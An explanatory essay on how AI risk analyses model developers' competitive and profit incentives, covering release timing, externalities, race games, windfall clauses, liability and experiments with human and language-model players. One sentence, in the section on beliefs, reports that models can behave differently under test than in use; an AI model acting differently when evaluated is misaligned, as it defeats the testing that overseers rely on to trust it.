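# How AI safety analyses model the economic and political incentives of AI developers

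## What an incentive model is and where risk analyses use one

A handful of companies, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Research on the dangers of AI mostly concerns the technology, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or act against its operators' instructions. But the danger to the public also depends on what developers build, how long they test it and when they release it, so anyone who forecasts that danger has to make assumptions about how developers choose. An incentive model is a set of assumptions about who decides, what they want, what they believe and what constrains them, which an analyst uses to predict their behaviour. Economists write such models in equations. In writing on AI risk, the incentive model is often just a remark that competition will push companies to cut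 corners.

Different kinds of risk analysis include remarks of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence for policymakers, discusses competition as a market failure, noting that a company that delays a release for more tests may lose market share to a less cautious one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, lists competition between developers or states as a separate risk category alongside dangerous capabilities. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) identifies what competitive pressure could affect, including the thoroughness of evaluation, safety margins and the timing of deployment. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, and that analysts need to establish its effect in the setting they are assessing.

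### Release now, or test for three more months

Take one setting, then. A developer has a finished model. It can release the model now, or spend three more months on safety tests.

Real tests have run both longer and shorter than that. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* reports that OpenAI spent up to six months testing GPT-4 before release, and that testers found dangerous capabilities two months in, according to a person familiar with the process. For the later o3 model, testers had days. Sources attributed the rush to OpenAI's wish to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which cites a Financial Times report. All of this comes from unnamed insiders. If they are right, a test as short as o3's could easily have missed a problem that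 took two months to find in GPT-4.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) describe what a developer loses by waiting while it runs tests. The tests cost money and take staff time. The greater loss may be the advantage of being first: the early company wins customers who then find it troublesome to switch, and it gets scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. They concede that this advantage does not always exist. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business scholars think that latecomers more often come out ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called even a six-week delay in training "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety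 concerns*. On that estimate, a three-month delay could use up a developer's whole lead.

Yet developers sometimes delay releases. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the company's head of safety systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that two months later Anthropic postponed the general release of some models until it had better systems for detecting misuse. On these accounts, OpenAI hurried one model and held back another, and the profit motive alone cannot explain both decisions.

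### Four things a prediction needs

"The developer" is shorthand for several people who may disagree about the three months. The founder may want the tests while investors want the revenue, or the other way round. Staff can also influence the decision, as when OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a slower form of staff influence. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He is describing his own company's strategy, so his account deserves some skepticism. A board can overrule a founder, and a state can overrule everyone if the law lets a regulator stop a release.

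Shareholders may not always punish caution, although analyses usually assume they do. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the company as under pressure to manage Wall Street's expectations. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the model delays. The rise is some evidence against the assumption, though one day's price movement does not show why people bought.

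The second ingredient is what the deciders want. Most formal models assume profit and nothing else. Askell and colleagues adopt this assumption while saying that they do not find it plausible. Their reason is that other motives, such as not wanting to hurt people, will nearly always favour more caution, so a pure profit-seeker makes a useful worst case. I̶t̶ is

 not obvious that the other motives are so benign. A founder who wants the prestige of being first, or who fears that a hostile state will get there sooner, might release earlier than a profit-seeker would. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as driven by profit can be self-fulfilling.

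A developer's choices depend on what it believes as well as what it wants. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and choose how fast to advance. If AI capabilities run ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, the only stable outcome is that both race. When it is high, racing is no longer stable but restraint is, and at intermediate levels either can happen. The firms in the model know the risk, but real developers have to estimate it, so two companies that care equally about profit could make opposite choices about the three months because one believes the risk is higher. Their choices also depend on how informative they expect the tests to be, which is uncertain because models can behave differently under test than in use, according to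 the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Rivals, capital and law constrain what a developer can do. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a developer that cannot show revenue may not be able to pay for the next one. Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* lists domestic and foreign competition, the profit motive and President Donald Trump's resistance as obstacles to the slowdown that several AI executives called for in September 2026. Of these, the profit motive is a want rather than a constraint. The distinction matters because an executive who explains a model's release by saying "our rivals left us no choice" is claiming a constraint, and the release alone cannot show whether the claim is true.

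### The basic concepts in figures

This example uses invented figures to make the standard concepts exact. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the finished model has a serious flaw, which the developer would find and fix with three months of testing. If the developer releases the flawed model, it loses $5 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and outsiders suffer $45 billion of harm. Waiting costs the developer $300 million, of which $50 million is due to revenue arriving later and $250 million to customers leaving for a rival that releases in the meantime.

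The tests save the developer an average of $100 million (2% of $5 billion) but cost it $300 million, so a developer that wants only profit releases without them. The tests would also have spared outsiders an average of $900 million, but that saving does not add to the developer's profit. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which can injure pedestrians as well as the car's buyer.

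Now the rival has an identical model and the same choice. The table shows the developer's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, compared with the outcome if both companies release at once.

| | Rival waits | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | +50 | −200 |
| Developer releases | +250 | 0 |

The developer earns more by releasing, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release and earn nothing, although each would have earned $50 million if both had waited. This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each does better by going ahead.

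In practice, companies can shorten their tests rather than skip them. If the rival cuts its tests to two months, the developer may cut to six weeks, and the rival then has a reason to cut again. This is a race to the bottom, in which each rival lowers its safety effort because the others may do so. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues ask why these companies do not race to the bottom too. They think the most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and customers' demands have raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level.

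Political economy is the study of how ownership, markets and political power shape decisions. Political economists try to explain the figures themselves, including why the developer's owners care so much about $250 million of customers and who wrote the laws under which $45 billion of harm can fall on outsiders. A publicly funded laboratory with no shareholders might face quite different figures for the same three months.

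### From diagnosis to remedy

A single decision can have more than one of these causes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the pressure to race into impatience for profit, the risk imposed on others, and the contest with rivals. In the invented case, these correspond roughly to the $50 million, the $900 million and the $250 million. The split is useful because a policy that removes one part can leave the others unchanged.

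If companies skip safety tests because they are racing each other, coordination can solve the problem. A binding agreement to test for three months raises each company's gain from zero to $50 million. This works only because the tests are worth more to each company than a shared delay costs. If a developer's own loss from a flaw fell to $1 billion, the tests would save it only $20 million, which is less than the delay costs. Both companies would then agree to release without testing, and outsiders would still bear an average of $900 million in harm from each model.

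When a developer does not bear the cost of the damage it causes, the remedy is liability or a tax. A developer that had to pay for all $50 billion of damage would value the tests at $1 billion and would wait even if its rival did not. A charge of a little over $200 million on any release that skipped the tests would also make it wait. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a form of liability borrowed from nuclear power, under which developers would pay for certain catastrophes, up to a cap, whether or not they were at fault. The paper defends the cap on the grounds that bankruptcy limits liability anyway and that a stated limit makes the risk insurable. Bankruptcy does weaken the incentive to wait. If the most the developer can lose is $10 billion, it values the tests at $200 million and releases without them.

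Courts may also set damages that don't match the harm. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that juries have awarded very different damages for similar injuries. Regulators can instead require a minimum level of safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models everyday errors but not catastrophes, and finds that such rules raise safety spending, though strict ones may drive the company that supplies the AI model out of the market.

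Better evidence can help when a developer underestimates a risk. Suppose the developer thinks the chance of a flaw is 0.2% when it is really 2%. Even with full liability, it values the tests at only $100 million, so it releases. Evidence of the true chance would change its decision. Without liability, the developer would release even if it knew the chance was 2%. It would wait regardless of the rival only if the evidence pointed to a chance of around 10%, which would raise its own expected loss to $500 million. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the view that a lack of information is not always the problem. Participants in a simulated race responded to what their opponent had done, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The study concludes that competition, and not just underestimation of risk, can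 produce unsafe choices, though its participants were playing a stylised game rather than running companies.

If ownership is the cause, the remedy is to change who controls the company or whom its directors must serve. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026), an essay on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, argues for duties to people other than majority shareholders, higher taxes on profits and strong antitrust enforcement. It also points to Apertus, a model that Swiss public institutions built as a public good. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) goes further and attributes the danger to an economy that aims at endless growth. However, a new owner would not guarantee caution, because a government that controlled the developer might skip the three months to beat another government.

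These remedies can conflict. Amodei wants the US government to let leading developers coordinate on safety without breaking antitrust law, which makes sense if the problem is a race. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks this waiver would let a few commercially aligned companies write the rules for everyone else. Someone who thinks the problem is concentrated ownership will side with Gomez, and may consider a pact between developers worse than the race.

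Critics complain that AI safety writers leave out commercial pressure and power, and blame the technology for problems caused by the economic system around it. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang said in 2021 that "most fears about AI are best understood as fears about capitalism."

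## Why rivals cut safety in the race game

Commercial pressure appears in one of the oldest formal models of AI risk, but only as a wish to finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams racing to build the first true AI, and assumes that this AI will be very powerful and could cause a disaster. The paper began as a technical report of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016.

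### The rules of the race

Each team has a capability, a number for how good it is at building AI, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance that this AI works as intended equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster.

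A team gets 1 if it wins and succeeds. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, the rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A company that would lose all its customers if a rival came first has a high e, even if its staff and the rival's are friends.

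### How far the leader has to cut

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's capability exceeds the next team's by Δ. Capability and safety use the same units, so if Δ is 0.2, the leader can be up to 0.2 safer than the next team and still win.

If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by going below s − Δ. Its chance of success would then be just under s − Δ, and so would its payoff. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut the leader when

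s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and his co-authors give.

With a capability lead of Δ = 0.2 and enmity of e = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To beat it, the follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for an expected payoff of 0.3. It gets the same payoff (0.5 × 0.6) by letting the leader win. At e = 1, the leader cuts its safety to 0.2, which creates an 80% chance of disaster even though the leader would prefer to be safer.

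Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach such a point gradually, as each lowers its safety slightly in response to the others. Teams that start out fully safe would stop at Δ/e, the safest stable level. Lower levels can also be stable, because a losing team gives up nothing by dropping its precautions, and a follower that has dropped all of them forces the leader to lower its safety to Δ.

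The e in the inequality is the follower's enmity, so a leader with no enmity toward its rival still has to cut safety if the rival would hate to lose. Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the gap Δ is small, in which case even mild enmity forces a large cut in safety.

The payoffs also imply that a leader can let the follower win and lose almost nothing, though the paper doesn't discuss this. In the earlier case of Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, if the leader commits to full safety, the follower can win with a safety level just below 0.8. The chance of disaster then falls from 50% to about 20%, and the follower's payoff rises from 0.3 to about 0.8, while the leader's falls only from 0.5 to about 0.48. At e = 1, the leader would get nothing by letting the follower win, so it would race.

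### More teams and more information

To calculate the average risk, the paper assumes that teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, capability mostly determines who wins the race, so a team gains little by cutting safety. When μ is close to zero, the only stable outcome is for every team to abandon safety altogether.

The teams may know every team's capability, only their own, or none. The paper argues that the last case was close to the truth in 2013, because researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. When no capabilities are known, all n teams choose the same safety s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would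 have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en). More teams mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk of causing a disaster if it wins.

The table applies the paper's formulas to races with μ = 2, and gives the chance of disaster.

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
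| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity between teams and extra teams both raise the risk in this game, as most people would expect. Surprisingly, so does information about where the teams stand. A team that doesn't know its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety. When every team's position is known to all, a leader with a rival close behind knows that it has to cut safety to stay ahead.

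Both results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, it falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The paper's abstract says that danger grows the more teams know, but the body of the paper includes an exception. The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. If μ and e are both low, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.2, the risk is 35% when capabilities are public and 72% when they are private.

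Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams and steering research towards methods where cutting corners gains little. They also see a case for secrecy when skill matters a lot or enmity is high, but acknowledge that secrecy makes trust harder to build. This conflict affects any real policy of openness between developers, and the model can't be used to resolve it because enmity in the model doesn't depend on what the teams know.

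### Paying the losers

If rivals cut safety because losing is so bad, one remedy is to make losing less bad. To distribute wealth more fairly, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020 that AI developers adopt a windfall clause, a promise to donate much of any extremely large future profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds this clause to the race game and finds that it can also make the race safer.

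The winner now gives away a share τ of the prize. Firms may value donated money less than money they keep, so the model includes a second enmity parameter, d, for the donations. At d = 0, a firm values a donated dollar as much as its own, and at d = 1 it places no value on it. A successful winner gets 1 − τd instead of 1. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), which is its old payoff on the share the winner keeps plus the value it places on the donations. The firms then behave as if their enmity had shrunk from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

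In the earlier case, Δ = 0.2, e = 0.4 and the leader's safety is 0.5. If d = 0.2, a pledge of 56% of the prize cuts effective enmity to 0.2, and the leader can adopt full safety. Although the leader has promised away more than half of its winnings, its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.89 because it no longer faces an even chance of disaster. The follower's expected payoff also rises, from 0.3 to 0.71.

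Firms don't have to be very generous for this to work. In what Bova and colleagues call a typical race, with two firms, μ = 2 and e = 0.5, the firms gain by pledging the entire windfall if d is at most about 0.4. They gain more when the race is more dangerous. But a leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe has no reason to sign.

A firm might wait for its rivals to sign and then benefit from the safer race without signing itself, so the paper suggests a clause that takes effect only if every competitor joins. The winner might also break its promise, since a company with the most powerful technology may be hard to sue. Bova and colleagues reply that firms have a lot to gain from making the promise credible, which is true but doesn't explain how they could do it. The clause also assumes that the winner can divide the prize, which is possible with profits but difficult with the prestige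 of having been first.

### The race as a repeated game

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds, whereas in Armstrong's race everything happens at once. In each round, two firms share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. A safe firm pays a cost c and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe firm pays nothing and moves at a faster speed, v. There may also be a large prize for whoever finishes the last round first. A firm that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

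The table shows what a firm earns per round before any setback, for b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Firm safe | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(v + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Firm unsafe | vb/(v + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

This calculation leaves out the final prize for now and assumes that each firm is either always safe or always unsafe. The setback multiplies the payoffs in the unsafe row by 1 − p. If both firms are unsafe, each expects 2(1 − p), which is more than the 1 they would each get from mutual safety when p is below 0.5. Against a safe rival, a firm expects 2.4(1 − p) from being unsafe and gets 1 from being safe, so being unsafe is better when p is below about 0.58. Against an unsafe rival, it expects 2(1 − p) from being unsafe and gets 0.6 from being safe, so being unsafe is better when p is below 0.7.

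| Chance of a setback | Best reply to a safe rival | Best reply to an unsafe rival | Better for both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both unsafe |
| 0.5 to 0.58 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Both safe |
| 0.58 to 0.7 | Safe | Unsafe | Both safe |
| Above 0.7 | Safe | Safe | Both safe |

Between 0.5 and 0.58, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. Between 0.58 and 0.7, they are in a coordination game. Each firm is willing to be safe if it trusts the other to be safe, so a credible promise would be enough without a penalty. Above 0.7, a firm stays safe out of self-interest.

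With these payoffs, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma only when the risk falls within a range eight percentage points wide, though people who describe AI development as a race often assume they are in one.

When the final prize is much larger than the income from each round, the dilemma covers a range of p about four times as wide. Mutual safety is better for the firms once p exceeds 1 − 1/v, or 0.33, but being unsafe remains the best reply to a safe rival up to p = 0.67. Above 0.67 mutual safety is stable, but firms may not reach it. Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 firms that copy whichever strategy earns more, and the population tends towards safety only when p exceeds 0.78. With five firms in each race, the threshold rises to 0.94, because a single unsafe firm is enough to beat all the safe ones.

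Retaliation doesn't help when the prize is large. The simulated population includes firms that start safe and then copy their rival's last move, a strategy that often sustains cooperation in repeated games. But by the time such a firm responds, the unsafe firm is already a step ahead and will take the prize.

Han and colleagues conclude that firms may be too cautious in long races, where the prize is too remote to matter. With the payoffs above, firms that copy their rivals can keep unsafe ones from taking over once p exceeds 0.25, although both firms would earn more by being unsafe until p reaches 0.5. They say policy should encourage risk-taking in such cases because it would raise social welfare. But they measure social welfare by the average payoff of the firms in the race, so a regulator that cares about anyone else has no reason to follow this advice.

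### People and language models in the race

Both papers deduce what players would do if they pursued their payoffs. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested whether paid volunteers do so. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and their main analysis covers 338.

The volunteers played in pairs, each as a company, with the round payoffs from the table above. A safe move took a player one step forward, and an unsafe move took them one and a half. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. When the game ended, whoever had gone further won 100 units, worth £2. A winner could then lose all its earnings in a setback. The probability of a setback was the fraction of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or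 90%, depending on the group.

From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time under the 10% cap and 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% caps. The researchers had predicted that players would be safer at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The researchers added the 10% group later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, didn't predict their moves. A simulation of firms that copy success, with one standard choice of settings, predicts unsafe play of about 99% under the 10% cap, 98% under the 60% cap and 2% under the 90% cap, which is far from how players behaved.

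The payoffs make these results less surprising. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe get 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe expect 61 units each under the 10% cap, 27 under the 60% cap and only 7 under the 90% cap. But a player whose rival is always safe needs just one unsafe move to win the whole prize. Even under the 90% cap, one unsafe move in nine carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and the player expects about 99 units instead of 59. Much as in Armstrong's game, players gain by being slightly less safe than their rival, and a higher cap does little to remove that incentive.

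The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's move. In a regression that included each player's last move and position, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival's last move was unsafe. This fits a race to the bottom, though the researchers warn that the association may not be causal.

The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, rests on weaker evidence. In the fullest regression, players who were behind were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe move only if both players had just played safe. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those in front were more likely to repeat it. The result for safe pairs is only just statistically significant, and it loses significance when the regression leaves out players' opening moves. The researchers hadn't planned any of these analyses in advance. The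 rules may also have encouraged players who were behind to play unsafe, because only winners faced the setback. Someone far behind risked nothing by playing unsafe unless they caught up.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., August 2026) had seven language models play the same game and compared their first five rounds with those of the human players. The models' rates of unsafe play ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rate was 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for its Claude Opus 5 and 56% for the humans. Individual models mostly kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while the humans varied a great deal.

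It isn't clear that a model playing the game understands it, so these rates aren't a reliable ranking of how safe the models are. Pham and colleagues tested understanding on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wasn't one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly answered only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. The rates also varied greatly with the instructions. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

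Two of the models also played races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither set of rates shows the steady rise that the formal models suggest. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompt, so this isn't a clean test of the theory.

The two studies are better evidence about the theory than about developers. Players with identical payoffs behaved very differently, so someone who knew a developer's payoffs exactly could still wrongly predict its behaviour. The human study supports one part of the theory, that players match each other's risks, but its players had only a few pounds at stake.

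### When the harm falls on everyone

In both experiments, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The worry about AI is that one developer's mistake could harm everybody, and it isn't obvious how people would play if a setback hurt every player. Some might take more risks because the harm would be shared, and some might take fewer because they don't want to hurt anyone. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their experiment covers only private risk.

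In a supplement, Han and colleagues extend the theoretical version of the game so that an unsafe firm's disaster can hit its safe rival too. This makes little difference when the final prize is large, but in long races it makes unsafe play more common. A firm gains little from its own caution if its rival can ruin it anyway, as the payoffs in the table above show. If the disaster destroys both firms' earnings, a safe firm with an unsafe rival expects 0.6(1 − p), but it would expect 2(1 − p) if it were unsafe as well. Being unsafe is now the better reply to an unsafe rival at every level of risk, so there is no longer a range in which safety is always the better choice.

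This result depends on Han and colleagues' assumption that two unsafe firms are no more likely to suffer a disaster than one. If each firm can cause a disaster independently, and either disaster ruins both, then mutual unsafety is worth only 2(1 − p)². Safety is again always the better choice above p = 0.7. But mutual safety is now better for both firms from p = 0.29 instead of 0.5, while being unsafe is still the best reply to a safe rival up to 0.58. The range of p that creates a prisoner's dilemma is therefore more than three times as wide as it was with private risk. Two AI developers working on different models seem closer to this case, although their models might share a flaw if they use the same methods.

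Neither version counts people outside the race. Suppose the risk is again private between the firms, but each disaster also harms outsiders by 10 units. If everyone is counted, mutual safety is better once the risk reaches about 8%, but the firms prefer mutual unsafety until it reaches 50%. Between those two levels, an agreement between the firms wouldn't help, which is the externality problem from the three-month example.

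Armstrong's game avoids part of this difficulty because a disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. But it still includes only the teams' losses, and there is no limit to how far the public's losses might exceed a team's.

### What the race game leaves out

Armstrong's race model has no government. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, a reader suggested adding a regulator. The reader also argued that teams would need some safety just to make a product that works in the real world. If so, cutting safety would sometimes slow a team down, and the assumption that every precaution reduces speed would be wrong.

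Han's version includes a simple regulator, which may catch an unsafe firm and take away its income for that round. This is very effective when there is no final prize. If the regulator catches unsafe firms half the time, being unsafe is the best reply to a safe rival only when p is below 0.17, compared with 0.58 without a regulator, and it is never the best reply to an unsafe rival. But when the final prize is large, the same regulator makes no difference, because one round's income is trivial compared with the prize. A law that fines a developer some of its current revenue might fail for the same reason if the developer thinks it is about to build something worth far more.

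These models also leave out a developer's investors and staff, though the existing variables can represent some of their influence. An investor with shares in two rival companies cares less which of them wins, and pressure from such investors would lower the enmity e. If engineers resign when their employer cuts safety, the cut reduces capability as well as saving time, and may not be worth making. The best answer to the complaint that the race game ignores such people is probably that anything affecting a developer's choice should show up as a change in its payoffs or its capability. But the model takes those quantities as given, so it can't explain why enmity between developers is high, or who could lower it.

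Differing beliefs about risk are harder to dismiss. The race game assumes that all teams agree on how dangerous a given level of safety is. Suppose the follower instead thinks every risk of disaster is half as large as it really is. With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.4, it would undercut the leader at any level of safety, as long as it could still lower its own. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.2, where the follower would need negative safety to win. With accurate beliefs, the leader's safety was 0.5. A rival that is too optimistic therefore lowers the leader's safety as much as one with e = 1, and building trust won't help if the problem is optimism rather than distrust.

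Defenders of these models accept that they are simple. Armstrong and his co-authors list several refinements in a footnote, including uncertain capabilities and levels of enmity that vary between teams, but say that the simple model is enough for useful insights. Bova and colleagues point out that real players also lobby, collaborate, monitor and punish each other. They think researchers should add such behaviour when it reveals a way to improve the outcome, as they did with the windfall clause. They expect their main conclusions to hold in many similar models. Han and colleagues argue that theory has to come first because data on the AI race are hard to get.

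These are reasonable defences of using the race game to find out which factors matter, such as the size of the lead and how much the loser loses, but they don't justify using it to estimate how likely a disaster is. Nobody has measured e or Δ for a real pair of developers, and in the worked examples, changing e alone raises the risk from 50% to 80%.

Armstrong's game also makes an assumption that favours the developers, which is that safety only slows a team down, so a team without rivals would always choose full safety. A company that has to pay for safety out of its profits might choose less, even without rivals.

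## How much safety a profit-seeking company buys

Suppose a developer has no rivals and cares only about profit. A serious accident would still cost it money, so it has a reason to spend on safety. It keeps spending until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar.

Say that spending x billion dollars on safety cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1/(1 + x). With no spending, the chance is 10%. The first billion halves it, and each further billion achieves less than the one before. If an accident costs the company L billion dollars, its total expected cost is

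x + 0.1L/(1 + x)

and one more dollar of safety saves it 0.1L/(1 + x)² dollars. The company stops when this saving falls to one dollar, which happens at 1 + x = √(0.1L).

A company that would lose $40 billion in an accident spends $1 billion on safety and leaves a 5% risk. Suppose the accident does $1,000 billion of damage in total, most of it to other people. A company that had to bear all of the damage would spend $9 billion and leave a 1% risk. At the first company's level of spending, another dollar spent on safety would reduce its own expected loss by one dollar and everyone else's by $24.

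The table shows what the company does as its share of the $1,000 billion grows. The last column adds its safety spending to the average damage from accidents. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Loss the company bears | Safety spending | Remaining risk | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 7.1% | 71 |
| 40 | 1 | 5% | 51 |
| 400 | 5.3 | 1.6% | 21 |
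| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 19 |

A company that bears $400 billion of the damage, less than half, comes close to the best result, while one that bears $10 billion or less spends nothing on safety. These figures depend on an invented formula, and nobody knows the real one. But whenever more spending would keep reducing the risk, a company that bears only part of the damage spends too little.

### Why the company's loss is smaller than the harm

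In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe this gap as a typical market failure. They argue that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of their examples is AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, where the psychological and social harm falls on the victims.

Each of these features lowers L in the formula. If victims can prove what caused their losses only one time in four, a company that would have expected to pay $40 billion now expects to pay $10 billion, so it spends nothing on safety. A loss 15 years away also counts for only about a quarter of its size if the company discounts the future at 10% a year. A harm of $200 to each of 200 million people adds up to $40 billion too, but few people would sue over $200.

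Victims can already sue AI companies. Bengio and colleagues think it is unclear how well this will work, because victims may struggle to link a harm to a particular design choice, especially when companies don't publish how they manage risks. The developer, the company that built an application on its model, the business that deployed the application and the user may also share responsibility.

These analyses cite mostly indirect evidence. They support the general point about incentives with a textbook on environmental policy, a review of tobacco regulation and a paper on short-term thinking and the financial crisis. They cite Askell and colleagues and several race models, including Han's, for the claim that cautious companies fall behind rivals. Pollution and tobacco are reasonable comparisons because outsiders bear part of the harm in both cases. But while these sources explain why developers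 might spend too little on safety, they don't measure the shortfall.

### What competition does to safety spending

Tsoy models a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, which use it to cut costs. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency, not the provider, would face the fine or damaged reputation from such an accident.

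The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safe, then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm then decides how much safety training to add for its own purposes and, finally, how much to sell. The total amount on sale determines the prices. More safety training means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns as in the formula above.

Although accidents cost the provider nothing, it has a reason to prevent them. A safer model is worth more to the firms, so the provider can charge more for it. But the provider gets only part of this extra value through bargaining, so it may spend less on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The firms would then gain as a group by paying it to do more, but they can't arrange this because each negotiates its fee separately.

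The firms usually spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it takes customers from its rivals, and it ignores what the rivals lose. Suppose accident costs halve whenever safety training doubles, and the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical). Under Tsoy's formulas, each firm then chooses a safety level above the one that would maximise joint profit, by about 15% with two firms and about 53% with five.

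In the same example, however, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety level by about 17%, because each firm sells less and so has less to lose from accidents. If the number of firms keeps growing, the trend eventually reverses. The provider's spending protects all its customers at once, so it earns a better return with more of them, and the provider can end up supplying so much safety that the firms add none of their own. Fiercer competition also has mixed effects. As two firms' products become more alike, the firms' safety level falls until similarity reaches about 0.67, then rises.

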